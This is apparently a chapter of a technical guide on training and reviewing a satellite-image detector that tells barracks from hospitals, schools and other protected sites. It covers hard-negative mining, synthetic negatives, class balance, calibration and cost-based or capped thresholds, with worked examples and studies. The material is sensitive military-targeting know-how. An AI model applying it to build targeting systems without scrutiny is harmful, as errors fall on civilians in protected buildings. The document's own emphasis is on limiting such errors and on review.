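Most protected objects never carry one of these emblems. Schools, homes and places of worship are not medical units, and hospitals need not display an emblem to be protected. Aid organisations use their own logos, too many for a dataset to cover evenly. Hinck and colleagues point out that most non-combatants wear no emblem either. If every hospital in the training set is marked, the model may learn to recognise the emblem instead of the hospital, and may then classify an unmarked hospital as a barracks. The training set therefore needs many unmarked hospitals, and errors on them need to be counted separately.

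## Finding hard negatives and adding them to the training data

Labels record which pictures show a hospital, but not which hospitals the model takes for barracks. Developers can find those only by running the model and looking at its mistakes. Hard-negative mining does this in a loop, which for the barracks detector goes as follows:

1. Train a first model on the labelled barracks and an ordinary sample of negatives.
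2. Run the model over the mining pool, a large collection of images that should contain no barracks.
3. Sort everything it flags by score, highest first. If the pool really has no barracks, every item on the list is a false alarm.
4. Check the top of the list by hand against maps, registers and other images, because some of the supposed false alarms may be barracks that nobody had labelled.
5. Add the confirmed false alarms to the training set as negatives, and tag each with its type, such as "hospital".
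6. Retrain the model and repeat from step 2 until a new round brings no improvement.
7. Test the final model on images of sites that played no part in any round.

Without the last step, the result will look better than it is. After two rounds, the model has trained on its worst mistakes in the pool, so a low false alarm rate on that pool is weak evidence that the model will rarely mistake hospitals elsewhere for targets.

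### Why easy negatives add so little

The model computes a number *z* for each image patch and converts it into a score, *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a negative, the loss −ln(1 − *s*) changes with *z* at a rate of *s*, so the negative's effect on the model's parameters is proportional to its score. As training continues, the score of a patch of desert may fall to 0.0001, and it then takes 9,000 such patches to have the same effect as one hospital that scores 0.9.

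Random sampling rarely selects the useful cases. The model in the invented example flagged ten hospitals among 9,900 civilian buildings. Training programs usually process the data in small batches, and a random batch of 32 negatives would include one of those hospitals about once in every 31 batches. Easy negatives can still add up when there are millions of them, so some developers use focal loss, a formula that reduces their share further.

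### From face detectors to online mining

The loop dates from the 1990s, when Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio built a face detector at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Almost any image without a face could serve as a negative, so they started with a small set, ran the detector on pictures without faces and added its false detections to the set. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs did the same for pedestrians in 2005. They trained a detector using 12,180 random patches from photographs without people as negatives, searched the same photographs for false alarms and retrained the detector with those added. One round helped considerably, but further rounds made little difference.

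*Sequential Hard Mining* (Lafarge and Koelzer, 2025) also reports gains that levelled off quickly, in this case for detecting dividing cells in microscope images. The F1 score rose from 0.561 after the first round of training to 0.813 after the second and 0.818 after the third. The paper notes that hard-negative mining has been standard in its field since a detector published in 2013.

In 2016 Abhinav Shrivastava, Abhinav Gupta and Ross Girshick moved the search for hard negatives inside the training program. At each step, their online version scores all the candidate regions in a few training images and updates the model using only those with the highest loss. It needs no separate pool, and its selections adapt as the model changes. But nobody checks the examples it picks, and a region with a wrong label will be picked repeatedly because its loss stays high. Unless developers add logging,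 there is no record of which examples were picked. Online mining can also choose only from images already in the training set. For a targeting dataset, it can supplement the slower loop but cannot replace the check by hand.

### A worked example from French farms

*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to a civilian task, finding bio-digesters, which are farm plants that turn manure and crop waste into methane. From above, a bio-digester is a group of round tanks beside long piles of feedstock, and it looks like an oil depot, an industrial yard or an ordinary farm. The task is similar to finding barracks because the targets are rare and many other sites resemble them.

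They began with 203 known bio-digester sites in the Grand Est region, using 163 for training and 40 for validation, and added 163 background images without a bio-digester to the training set. They mined hard negatives from 5,096 images covering the whole department of Marne, where they knew of only 21 sites. After each of the first two rounds of training, they inspected the detections that matched no known site and added the 100 most confident false alarms to the training set as background. They kept the number of positives at 163. Early trials had shown that extra positives helped little, because most bio-digesters look alike.

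They then scored each model on a hard validation set, which included false alarms that they had kept out of training.

| Hard negatives added | Whole site | Feedstock piles | Tanks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The figures are average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks real objects above false alarms. The evaluation sorts all detections from highest to lowest score and calculates precision each time recall rises. Suppose an image has two tanks and the model makes three detections, of which the highest- and lowest-scoring are correct. Precision is 1 at the first tank and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is their mean, about 0.83. If the false alarm had scored lowest, average precision would have been 1. A detection counts as correct here if the overlap between its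 box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together. The last column, mean average precision, is the average over the three classes.

Tanks account for nearly three quarters of the rise in the mean, and almost all of their gain came in the second round. (The paper's text gives 0.16 as the starting score for tanks, but that is the score after the first 100 negatives.) De Senneville and colleagues suggest that the model learned to tell bio-digester tanks from oil tanks. That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out three other explanations.

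First, some of the gain may have come from having more negatives of any kind. The number of background images rose from 163 to 363, and no comparison model was trained with 200 random ones instead.

Another is that the validation set contains images chosen because a model had raised a false alarm on them. If that was the first model, this selection partly caused its low starting score, and almost any retrained model would have scored higher.

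The third possibility is chance, because the paper gives only one result per round and does not show how much the scores vary across repeated runs of the same training.

Marne was the test region, but it also supplied images for the pool, so any model trained on the mined negatives had already been trained on images from there. The paper reports that the detector found 18 of Marne's 21 known sites. Brittany is a cleaner test because it supplied no mined negatives. The detector found 96 of 179 known sites there, or 54 per cent, against 84 per cent in Grand Est. About 71 per cent of its Brittany detections were real bio-digesters, against 81 per cent in Grand Est.

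Mining also depends on the sensor's resolution. In a separate comparison of image sources, average precision for tanks was 0.98 with half-metre pixels, 0.89 with 1.5-metre pixels and zero with 10-metre pixels. More pictures of oil tanks would not help at 10 metres, because the model cannot detect tanks at that resolution.

### An experiment that varied the negatives

Son, Choi and colleagues came closer to providing the missing control in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do* (October 2026). They trained a model to find small drones in thermal video using labels that recorded only whether a frame contained a drone. In a side experiment, they changed the mix of drone-free frames.

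Researchers ranked the drone-free frames in each of 65 videos by local contrast, meaning how strongly the most conspicuous spot in the frame stood out from its surroundings. They counted high-contrast frames as hard. Seven training sets then kept the easiest 25, 50 or 75 per cent of these frames, all of them, or the hardest 75, 50 or 25 per cent. The researchers repeated frames in the smaller sets so that each set had 15,596 negative entries, drawn from as few as 3,901 different frames. An eighth set kept a random half. They trained a model on each set three times, from different random starting points.

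The score was the share of drone frames in which the model's strongest response lay within 16 pixels of the drone. Average scores for the seven mixes had a standard deviation of 0.0162, compared with 0.0169 for repeated runs of the same mix. Son and colleagues concluded that they could not call any mix better than another. A small effect is still possible, because chance alone should give averages of three runs a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

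This result neither confirms nor contradicts the French one. A frame with a bright spot may be easy for the model, so the "hard" frames were not necessarily those where it raised false alarms. The score also excluded frames without a drone, which is where most of the benefit of hard negatives should appear. Another part of the same study shows that methods with similar scores can perform very differently when false alarms are limited. A simple method that compares each frame with the preceding ones scored 0.551, close to the main model's 0.566. But when both had to stay below one false alarm for every two frames, the simple method detected 0.6 per cent of the drones and the main model 48 per cent.

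In another experiment, on helicopters filmed from the air, three runs on identical data scored between 0.025 and 0.575. Variation this large could produce a jump like the one in the French tank scores, although there is no evidence that it did. Before crediting an improvement to mining, developers should train each version several times, including a version with the same number of random negatives in place of the mined ones.

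### Hand-picked negatives

Developers can also choose hard negatives themselves, without first running a model to find them. Wang, Ma and Wu (2026) did this in *Breakout-picker* for ultrasound images of boreholes. Geologists search these images for breakouts, which are places where stress has broken rock off the borehole wall. Wide fractures, grooves worn by the drill and recording faults can look much the same. The training data contained 135 examples with breakouts and 93 of these look-alikes, before it was augmented by flipping and shifting the images.

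The table compares the reported false positive rates with those of an earlier model trained only on examples with breakouts. The first two boreholes are at the Swiss laboratory that supplied the training data, though neither was used in training.

| Borehole | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| CB1, Switzerland | 48% | 14% |
| ST1, Switzerland | 54% | 39% |
| Hunt Well, Canada | 46% | 47% |
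| Hole 1256D, Pacific Ocean | 49% | 47% |

The two models also have different architectures, so the negatives may not account for all of the improvement at the Swiss site. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement elsewhere to negatives that came from a single dataset and did not cover the look-alikes at the other sites. Hospital negatives collected in one province could likewise fail to help in the next, which is another reason to collect them across the whole area of use.

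Hand-picking has a large advantage for a targeting dataset because developers can deliberately include hospitals, schools and mosques, which the law protects. Mining finds whatever the model confuses, which may be mostly warehouses, but it also finds confusions that nobody would have thought of. Developers can combine the two methods by assembling several hundred known hospitals, running the model over them and studying the ones with high scores. Hospitals that already score low add little to the next round of training, but they are worth keeping because retraining can make the model worse on them.

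### Synthetic negatives

When real pictures are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. A military field hospital may appear in very few satellite images, but developers can use a 3D model to show one in every season and from every angle. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists variety, control over the content and automatic labelling among its attractions for armed forces. Deng called synthetic data "not a silver bullet" and described its military use at the time as mostly experimental.

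*Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking* (Thapa, Katwal and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic hard negatives directly and found no benefit. The study used photographs of sand boils, small mounds of wet sand that warn of water seeping under a levee. An image generator produced pictures of muddy puddles, hoof prints, molehills and other things that inspectors often mistake for sand boils. An older public model then marked the areas it classified as sand boils in each picture, and the pictures with the worst errors were used most often in an extra phase of training.

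The new model marked 2.0 per cent of ordinary pixels as sand boil, up from 1.8 per cent. Overlap with the true outlines fell from 0.703 to 0.693, although another passage of the paper gives a larger fall. Either change could be chance, since identical training runs in the same study differed by up to 0.026 in overlap. Thapa and colleagues think the most likely reason for the failure is that the pictures were scored only once, by the older model. The new model had different weaknesses, and nobody looked for pictures that it got wrong. Another possible reason is that the 46 test photographs contained few of the look-alikes that the extra training was meant to address, since they came from a collection selected for clear sand boils.

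Generated images can also introduce a shortcut. If every barracks in a dataset is a real photograph and most hospitals are computer renderings, the model can learn to recognise the rendering. It will then score rendered hospitals low in testing but real ones as high as before. When Son and colleagues pasted patches showing drones into empty frames to make new positives, they also pasted patches of plain background into other empty frames and kept those labelled as negatives, so that signs of pasting did not predict the label. A targeting dataset can apply the same safeguard by rendering barracks and hospitals with the same software.

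Even with that precaution, the results were mixed. On one of the two thermal datasets, adding the pasted images did not change the detection rate, measured at a fixed number of false alarms. On the other, the rate fell from 63 to 49 per cent. Synthetic images of hospitals are worth trying where real ones are missing, but only tests on images of real hospitals can show whether they helped.

### Targets mistaken for negatives

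The mining loop labels negatives correctly only if the pool contains no targets, and few pools meet that condition. In Grand Est, the French detector flagged 311 places, of which 188 matched the database and 123 looked like false alarms. De Senneville and colleagues inspected the 123 and found that about 63 were real bio-digesters missing from the database. If they had automatically added all 123 to the training set as hard negatives, about half would have been targets. The highest-scoring detections are especially risky to add automatically, because a real target should score high.

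Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Semantic Guidance for Sparsely Annotated Remote Sensing Object Detection*, measured how much harm such errors can do. They removed 95 per cent of the labels from a public set of aerial images with 15 object classes, so that most planes, ships and vehicles became background. They then did the reverse of hard negative mining, reducing the weight during training of any negative that the model scored above a cut-off, because it might be an unlabelled object. This change alone raised mean average precision from 50.8 to 61.6 per cent.

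The technique suits a dataset with most of its labels missing, but it is dangerous for the barracks detector. The training program can't distinguish a hospital that scores 0.95 from an unlabelled barracks with the same score. If it reduces the weight of both, training will do little to correct the model's worst mistakes about hospitals. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the developers used any such technique and whether they exempted confirmed protected objects from it.

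Checking by hand is the alternative, but it is harder for barracks than for bio-digesters, whose tanks are visible from above. An analyst who sees only the image may mistake a flagged hospital for a barracks. De Senneville and colleagues added the sites they discovered to their database. If a military developer did the same, the hospital could enter the training data as a new positive and train the model to flag similar hospitals, which would be worse than losing a negative. When the evidence is unclear, the site should stay out of the barracks training data altogether.

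### Lost recall

Hard negatives lower the scores of everything that resembles them, including real targets. Suppose one barracks and three hospitals look identical at the sensor's resolution. The model has to give all four the same score, and the loss −ln(*s*) − 3 ln(1 − *s*) is lowest when *s* is 0.25. With only one hospital in the training set, the best score would have been 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, adding the other two hospitals to the training set removes all three from the target list, but it also removes the barracks. The model still can't tell the barracks from the hospitals, and only a better sensor or another source of information could make that possible.

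Training with look-alikes need not reduce recall when the objects do differ. The model trained this way missed fewer breakouts than the earlier model in two of the four boreholes and more in the other two. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that discarded any detection without a matching one on the opposite side of the borehole. At the Swiss site, this cut the false positive rate to 3 or 4 per cent, but the share of missed breakouts rose from 2 to 48 per cent in one borehole and from 11 to 51 per cent in the other. They accepted this because a few false breakouts can distort an estimate of underground stress, while a borehole usually has more breakouts than are needed for the estimate.

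Commanders may be less willing to miss half their targets. Lowering the threshold to recover those targets also makes the system mistake hospitals for targets again, so a reviewer needs the recall and the hospital errors at the same threshold, before and after mining. Developers can limit the number of missed targets by training more on them as well as on false alarms, as Lafarge and Koelzer did. In their method, any example that the best model of one round gets wrong becomes more likely to appear in the next.

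### Near-duplicates

The 100 highest-scoring false alarms may come from far fewer than 100 places. Overlapping image tiles can show the same hospital four times, and a satellite that passes every week will add more images of it. Adding all of these images to the training set mostly teaches the model about one building.

Son and colleagues found that their model located drones more often when its training frames came from more videos. It located the drone in 53 per cent of test cases when trained on 2,756 labelled frames from 65 videos, but in only 24 to 32 per cent when trained on about the same number of frames from between 7 and 11 videos. These frames included positives as well as negatives, but variety probably matters for images of hospitals too, since a hundred pictures of one compound show only one roof, one yard and one kind of wall. Developers can group false alarms by coordinates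 before ranking them and take only a few from each site, preferably from different seasons.

Duplicates do a different kind of harm when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. This is easy to overlook with synthetic images, because a generated picture may have the same layout as a real one. Thapa and colleagues found that 8 of the 41 outlines they used to generate sand boils came from test photographs. They removed the 111 pictures, out of 585, that were based on those outlines. Their general rule is to record the source image when generating a picture, because nobody can reliably work it out afterwards.

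New scenes are a hard test even without duplicates. In one experiment, Son and colleagues set a threshold that 5 per cent of drone-free frames exceeded. Of the drone-free frames from other recordings, 33 per cent exceeded it.

### A pool without hospitals

Mining can find errors only on objects that are in the pool. If the pool consists of farmland, desert and a test range, ten rounds of mining will produce sheds and rock formations but no hospitals. The results may still look excellent, because false alarms in the pool will fall with each round and may stop altogether. The model's scores for hospitals, however, will stay the same.

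Developers can create this gap when they try to keep barracks out of the pool. The simplest way to do that is to leave out towns and military districts, but most hospitals are there too. A random pool has a milder form of the same problem. In the invented example, hospitals make up 0.5 per cent of all buildings and the model flags a fifth of them, so a random pool of 1,000 buildings would yield about one hospital as a hard negative.

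A larger pool does not solve the problem if the developers keep only the highest scores. With 100,000 buildings, the same model would raise about 990 false alarms, of which about 100 would be hospitals. If most of those hospitals scored 0.7 and several hundred warehouses scored 0.9, the top 100 might include no hospitals. The developers should rank each protected class separately and inspect every hospital above the threshold.

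### What to look for in a mining log

A reviewer cannot tell from the finished training set alone how the negatives got there, so the log should trace each one from the pool to the training set. Thapa and colleagues set a good example by providing a list of the synthetic images admitted to each training run, a score for every synthetic negative and the random seeds needed to repeat the work. The log for a targeting dataset also needs to include the checks made by hand, because they are part of the evidence.

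| Entry in the log | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Source, region and dates of the pool, with the number of known hospitals, schools and other protected sites in it | Whether mining could have found the errors that matter |
| Model version and cut-off score for each round, with the number of false alarms raised and inspected | How many false alarms nobody looked at |
| Coordinates, image date, score, type and evidence for each candidate, with the name of the person who checked it | Whether the negatives are correct and come from different sites |
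| Candidates that the checkers left out as uncertain or relabelled as barracks | Whether a hospital has become a positive |
| Source image of every synthetic picture | Whether test images influenced the training set |
| Recall and errors by class on untouched sites, for several training runs and for a control with random negatives | Whether the mined negatives made the difference |

A hypothetical log entry for one round might read: "Pool, 212 known hospitals; 37 flagged; 31 confirmed and added; 4 uncertain, excluded; 2 relabelled as barracks. After retraining, 5 of 212 flagged." The fall from 37 to 5 is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the model has now trained on 31 of those hospitals. The reviewer needs the same count for hospitals that were never in the pool. But the reviewer should first ask for the evidence that the two relabelled sites are barracks, and for its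 date. If a log lists no hospitals among the false alarms, the number of hospitals in the pool shows whether the model was tested on any.

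## Setting class balance and the decision threshold

After finding hard negatives, developers must decide how many targets and non-targets to train on, and how high a score must be before the model flags a building. In most cities very few buildings are military objectives. If the training set copied those proportions, most training batches would contain no targets, so developers raise the share of targets. In the French bio-digester study, half of the training images contained a target, against 0.53 per cent of the test images. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008), a paper on picking out quasars from far more numerous stars, gives the usual reason, that roughly equal classes help an algorithm find the boundary between them. The practice is sound, but scores and test results from a balanced dataset do not apply directly to a city where targets are rare.

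### A city of 10,000 buildings

Suppose the detector from the earlier example, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, examines a city of 10,000 buildings that has 50 barracks instead of 100. The barracks are military objectives, and the other 9,950 buildings are civilian. The detector finds 45 barracks and also flags about 100 civilian buildings, so its precision falls from 48 per cent to about 31 per cent (45 out of 145).

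*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on unbalanced data, gives the general formula. With recall *R*, false positive rate *F* and base rate π:

precision = *R*π / (*R*π + *F*(1 − π))

On a test set of 1,000 barracks and 1,000 civilian buildings, the same detector would flag 900 barracks and 10 civilian buildings, a precision of 99 per cent. In a city the same size as the invented one but with only five barracks, its precision would be about 4 per cent. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states the share of targets in the test set. To reach 90 per cent precision in the invented city with the same recall, the detector could flag no more than five civilian buildings, a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent.

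### Correcting a score for the base rate

Individual scores need a similar correction, which is easiest to derive with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. For an image *x*, Bayes' theorem gives:

odds that *x* shows a target = [P(*x* | target) / P(*x* | non-target)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often targets look like *x* than non-targets do. The second is the odds of a target before anyone has looked at the image. Call the share of targets π₀ in training and π₁ in use. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both settings, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

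odds in use = odds in training × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

With equal classes in training, the last term is 1. In the city, targets are 0.5 per cent of buildings, so the middle term is 0.005/0.995, or 1/199. A score of 0.95 becomes odds of 19/199, which is a probability of about 0.087. An operator who takes 0.95 for near certainty is looking at a building that has about a 9 per cent chance of being a barracks. Even a 50 per cent chance requires a score of 0.995. (Precision at a threshold of 0.95 can still be 31 per cent, because the flagged buildings include many with much higher scores.)

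The correction changes what the scores mean but not their order. A hospital that outscored a barracks before the correction still does so afterwards.

#### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 95 per cent of the buildings it scores at 0.95 would be targets if targets were as common as in the training set. It also assumes that each class looks the same in use as it did in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this case, where only the proportions change, from cases where the classes also look different and the formula no longer holds.

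War can change how both classes look. Armies camouflage barracks and move troops into houses, so targets look less like the positives in the training set. Hospitals put up sandbags and tents, so they look more like targets. An army that requisitions schools raises the share of buildings in military use, but those buildings still look like schools, so the target class changes in appearance as it grows. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes a similar problem in weather forecasting. Today's atmosphere leads to tomorrow's rain, not the reverse, so it makes no sense to change how often it rains while holding fixed what the sky looks like before rain.

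Hard-negative mining also breaks the second assumption. Suppose hospitals are 0.5 per cent of civilian buildings, but developers have made them 10 per cent of the negatives. Hospitals' share of the negatives is then 20 times too high, so for an image that could only be a hospital or a barracks, the corrected probability of a barracks is too low. This error protects hospitals but lowers recall somewhat. Developers who want a true probability have to recalibrate the model on a random sample of buildings from the area of use.

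Calibration may also deteriorate when the data change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened even where accuracy partly held up.

The base rate in use is uncertain. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate it after deployment, but they too assume that each class still looks the same. Analysts could instead check a random sample of buildings by other means. In the invented city, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five barracks, which is consistent with any base rate from about 0.16 to 1.2 per cent. A building that scores 0.95 could then have anything from a 3 to an 18 per cent chance of being a barracks. Analysts could also use checked samples to test whether the observed errors fit a changed base rate, which is one possible cause of unreliable scores. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol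 for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates this for bank loans.

### Resampling, class weights and focal loss

Developers have three common ways to stop the many easy negatives from dominating training. Each affects false positives and the meaning of the scores differently.

**Resampling** changes how often the model trains on each class. Oversampling repeats rare examples and undersampling discards common ones. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. If developers raise the share of targets in any of these ways, scores rise across the board, and at an unchanged threshold the model finds more targets and raises more false alarms. Some detectors use a gentler rule called repeat factor sampling, in which the program repeats images containing a class by a factor of

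*r* = max(1, √(*t*/*f*))

where *f* is the share of images that contain the class and *t* is a cut-off that the developers choose. With *t* at 0.01, the program would use images of a class that appears in one image in 2,500 five times as often. It would not repeat a class that appears in more than 1 per cent of images.

**Class weights** leave the data alone and change the loss. With *y* equal to 1 for a target and 0 for anything else, the weighted loss is

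−*w*₁ *y* ln(*s*) − *w*₀ (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)

For images whose true probability of showing a target is *p*, the average loss is lowest when *s*/(1 − *s*) equals (*w*₁/*w*₀) × *p*/(1 − *p*). The weights therefore multiply the odds, just as a change in base rate does. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also notes that the weights determine the base rate implicit in the scores. Developers often weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. In the invented city, this would make *w*₁/*w*₀ equal to 199 and turn a true probability of 0.087 into a score of 0.95. Dividing the odds by 199 reverses the effect.

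At a fixed threshold, weighting targets more heavily raises false positives, and weighting negatives more heavily lowers them. Developers can also give extra weight to hospitals alone, which carries the same risk of reducing recall as adding more hospitals to the negatives.

**Focal loss** reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right. The loss is −(1 − *s*)^γ ln(*s*) for a positive and −*s*^γ ln(1 − *s*) for a negative. When γ is 0, this is the ordinary loss. When γ is 2, a hospital that scores 0.9 has about 1.9 million times the loss of a patch of desert that scores 0.01, compared with 230 times under the ordinary loss.

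That should help to reduce false positives on hospitals, provided the training set contains hospitals. But the formula gives the same emphasis to a barracks that an annotator has mistakenly labelled as a negative. The technique that Liao and colleagues designed for missing labels instead reduces the emphasis on high-scoring negatives. In its best setting, it multiplied the loss of any negative scoring above 0.9 by 0.15, which would also cancel much of the emphasis on hospitals.

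Focal loss also distorts the scores. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a model which minimises focal loss still ranks the most probable class first, but its scores are generally not true probabilities. With two classes, focal loss pulls the scores towards one half. When γ is 2, their equations give a score of 0.75 for a true probability of 0.95, and 0.25 for a true probability of 0.05. They also derived a formula that recovers the true probability, which developers should apply before correcting for the base rate. In practice the distortion can be partly helpful, because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

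#### Damage to calibration

A model trained on artificial proportions learns the wrong base rate, so its scores for the rare class are too high. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured this on five public datasets, none containing images, with two types of model built from decision trees. Liu used expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into ten bands by score and averaging the gap between each band's mean score and its actual share of positives.

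| Training method | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.052 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.555 |

Undersampling had the best F1 and by far the worst calibration, so a developer looking only at F1 would have chosen it. Recalibration, which fits a curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data, cut the SMOTE models' calibration error to 0.021. The base-rate formula could not correct these models because SMOTE's interpolated examples change what the rare class looks like as well as its share of the training data.

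On the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the training set of only about 50 examples, since a control model trained on equally few did just as badly. But the control's training data were balanced too, so it had learned the same wrong base rate, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wrong base rate from that of the small training set.

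### Does rebalancing help aerial detectors?

Much of the apparent benefit of resampling comes from moving the threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 combinations of dataset and model. SMOTE did better in 83.5 per cent of them on a measure that combines recall with the share of negatives left unflagged at the chosen threshold. On ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives across all thresholds, it did better in only 49.7 per cent. With two strong types of model, tuning the threshold alone beat SMOTE on the first measure. The benchmark used tabular data, and image detectors could differ. However, Functional Map of the World reports trying class weighting without success, and more recent studies of aerial images give little reason to expect large gains.

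Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Exponentially Weighted Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection Model Training*, reported that an exponential version of repeat factor sampling raised mean average precision from 0.49 to 0.55 in detecting fire, smoke, people and lakes in drone images. The gain probably came from chance or from some other difference between the runs. Even lakes, the rarest class, appear in 31 per cent of the training images. The best result used a cut-off of 0.0001, at which the new formula gives every class a repeat factor between about 1.03 and 1.05 and so hardly changes the sampling. At a cut-off of 0.1, the factors run from about 2.5 to 4.8, which changes the sampling much more, but the score was 0.48.

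*Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of satellite images with four military aircraft for every helicopter. The researchers added altered and computer-generated images until each class had about 18,000 examples. Mean average precision rose from 77.9 to 82.2 per cent, although the extra images may have helped for reasons other than balance. The best F1 rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, but the threshold that produced it fell from 0.78 to 0.394, so an operator who kept the old threshold would have run the new model far from its best setting.

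The balanced model correctly identified 15,382 aircraft and raised 2,340 false alarms on background. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues attribute many of these to duplicate boxes and to real aircraft that the annotators had missed. There is no matching count for the unbalanced model, so it is unclear whether balancing increased or reduced false alarms.

In *Improved YOLOv5s model for key components detection of power transmission lines* (2025), focal loss raised overall recall only from 92.5 to 92.7 per cent, while using augmented data instead raised it to 93.6 per cent. Focal loss raised recall for vehicles by about two points but lowered it for insulators by almost four. Recall does not measure false alarms, and the average precision scores for drone images do not show how often a detector flags a particular kind of look-alike. Developers of a barracks detector would have to measure for themselves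 how focal loss affects the rate at which it mistakes hospitals for barracks.

### A threshold based on costs

With a corrected probability in hand, developers can derive a threshold from the harm that each error does. Let *a* be the harm from flagging a civilian building and *b* the harm from missing a target. Flagging a building that has probability *p* of being a target carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and leaving it alone carries *pb*. Flagging does less expected harm when

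*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If flagging a civilian building is 19 times as bad as missing a barracks, the threshold is 0.95. These thresholds apply to the corrected probability, and in the invented city a model trained on equal classes would have to give a raw score of about 0.9997 to reach a corrected probability of 0.95.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the trade-off between errors that a raw threshold implies. A raw threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.087, which is the right threshold only if missing one barracks is about ten times as bad as flagging one civilian building. Whoever chose 0.95, which looks cautious, may never have intended that ratio.

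The harm assigned to an error can differ by type of building if the model gives a probability for each type. Suppose a building has a 60 per cent chance of being a barracks, a 30 per cent chance of being a hospital and a 10 per cent chance of being a warehouse. If missing a barracks or flagging a warehouse counts as 1 unit of harm and flagging a hospital counts as 10, the expected harm is 3.1 from flagging the building and 0.6 from leaving it alone. A system with a single threshold of 0.5 would have put the building on the target list because it is more than 50 per cent likely to be a barracks.

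In search and rescue, missing a person is worse than raising a false alarm. *MITE-Net* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-based detector for people in the sea, trained on the three highest-scoring negatives for every positive. It found everyone in the test video, with a false alarm rate of 67.7 per cent, which Xu and colleagues accepted because a missed swimmer may die. But when they reduced the number of candidate regions per frame from 25 to 10, the rate fell to 35.4 per cent and the detector still found everyone. Developers should therefore look for errors of one kind that they can remove without adding errors of the other, before they decide how to trade the two against each other.

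The value of *a* also depends on what happens after the system flags a site. If analysts reliably remove hospitals from the list, a false alarm only takes up their time. A designer who counts on this will set a lower threshold, so more hospitals will reach the analysts and they will be more likely to miss one.

### A cap on errors for protected objects

The alternative is to fix a maximum false positive rate for each class of protected object and then find as many targets as possible within it. In symbols, developers choose the threshold *t* that gives the highest recall *R*(*t*), subject to *F*ₖ(*t*) ≤ *c*ₖ for every protected class *k*, where *F*ₖ is the false positive rate on that class and *c*ₖ is its cap. Statisticians call this a Neyman–Pearson approach. In practice it takes four steps:

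1. Collect images of hospitals, schools and other protected objects that played no part in training.
2. Sort the scores within each class from highest to lowest.
3. For each class, find the lowest threshold that keeps the flagged share within the cap.
4. Use the highest of these thresholds, and report the recall that remains.

The next table applies this to the invented city, which now has 40 hospitals and 160 schools among its civilian buildings. The scores come from a model trained on classes of equal size.

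| Threshold | Barracks found, of 50 | Hospitals flagged | Schools flagged | All civilian buildings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 100 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 37 | 3% | 1% | 32 | 54% |
| 0.997 | 26 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 11 | 70% |

If the detector may flag at most 1 per cent of hospitals and 1 per cent of schools, only the last of these thresholds qualifies, and the detector then misses almost half of the barracks. With a cap of 3 per cent, the developers could use 0.99. If a missed barracks counts as 10 and a flagged civilian building as 1, the total harm is 150 at 0.95, 162 at 0.99 and 251 at the last threshold. The cost method would therefore select 0.95, where the detector flags a tenth of the hospitals.

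A cap can be set without knowing the base rate or having calibrated scores, because it depends only on how the model scores protected objects. It does require enough of those objects, since with 50 hospitals a single error is already 2 per cent and a cap of 1 per cent allows none. The cap also has to apply to each class separately. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows for a related problem that a guarantee which holds on average may fail for individual classes. It adds that when data change in unknown ways, only labelled examples from the new setting can supply accurate thresholds for each class. A threshold set on peacetime hospitals therefore needs checking against recent images of hospitals in the war zone.

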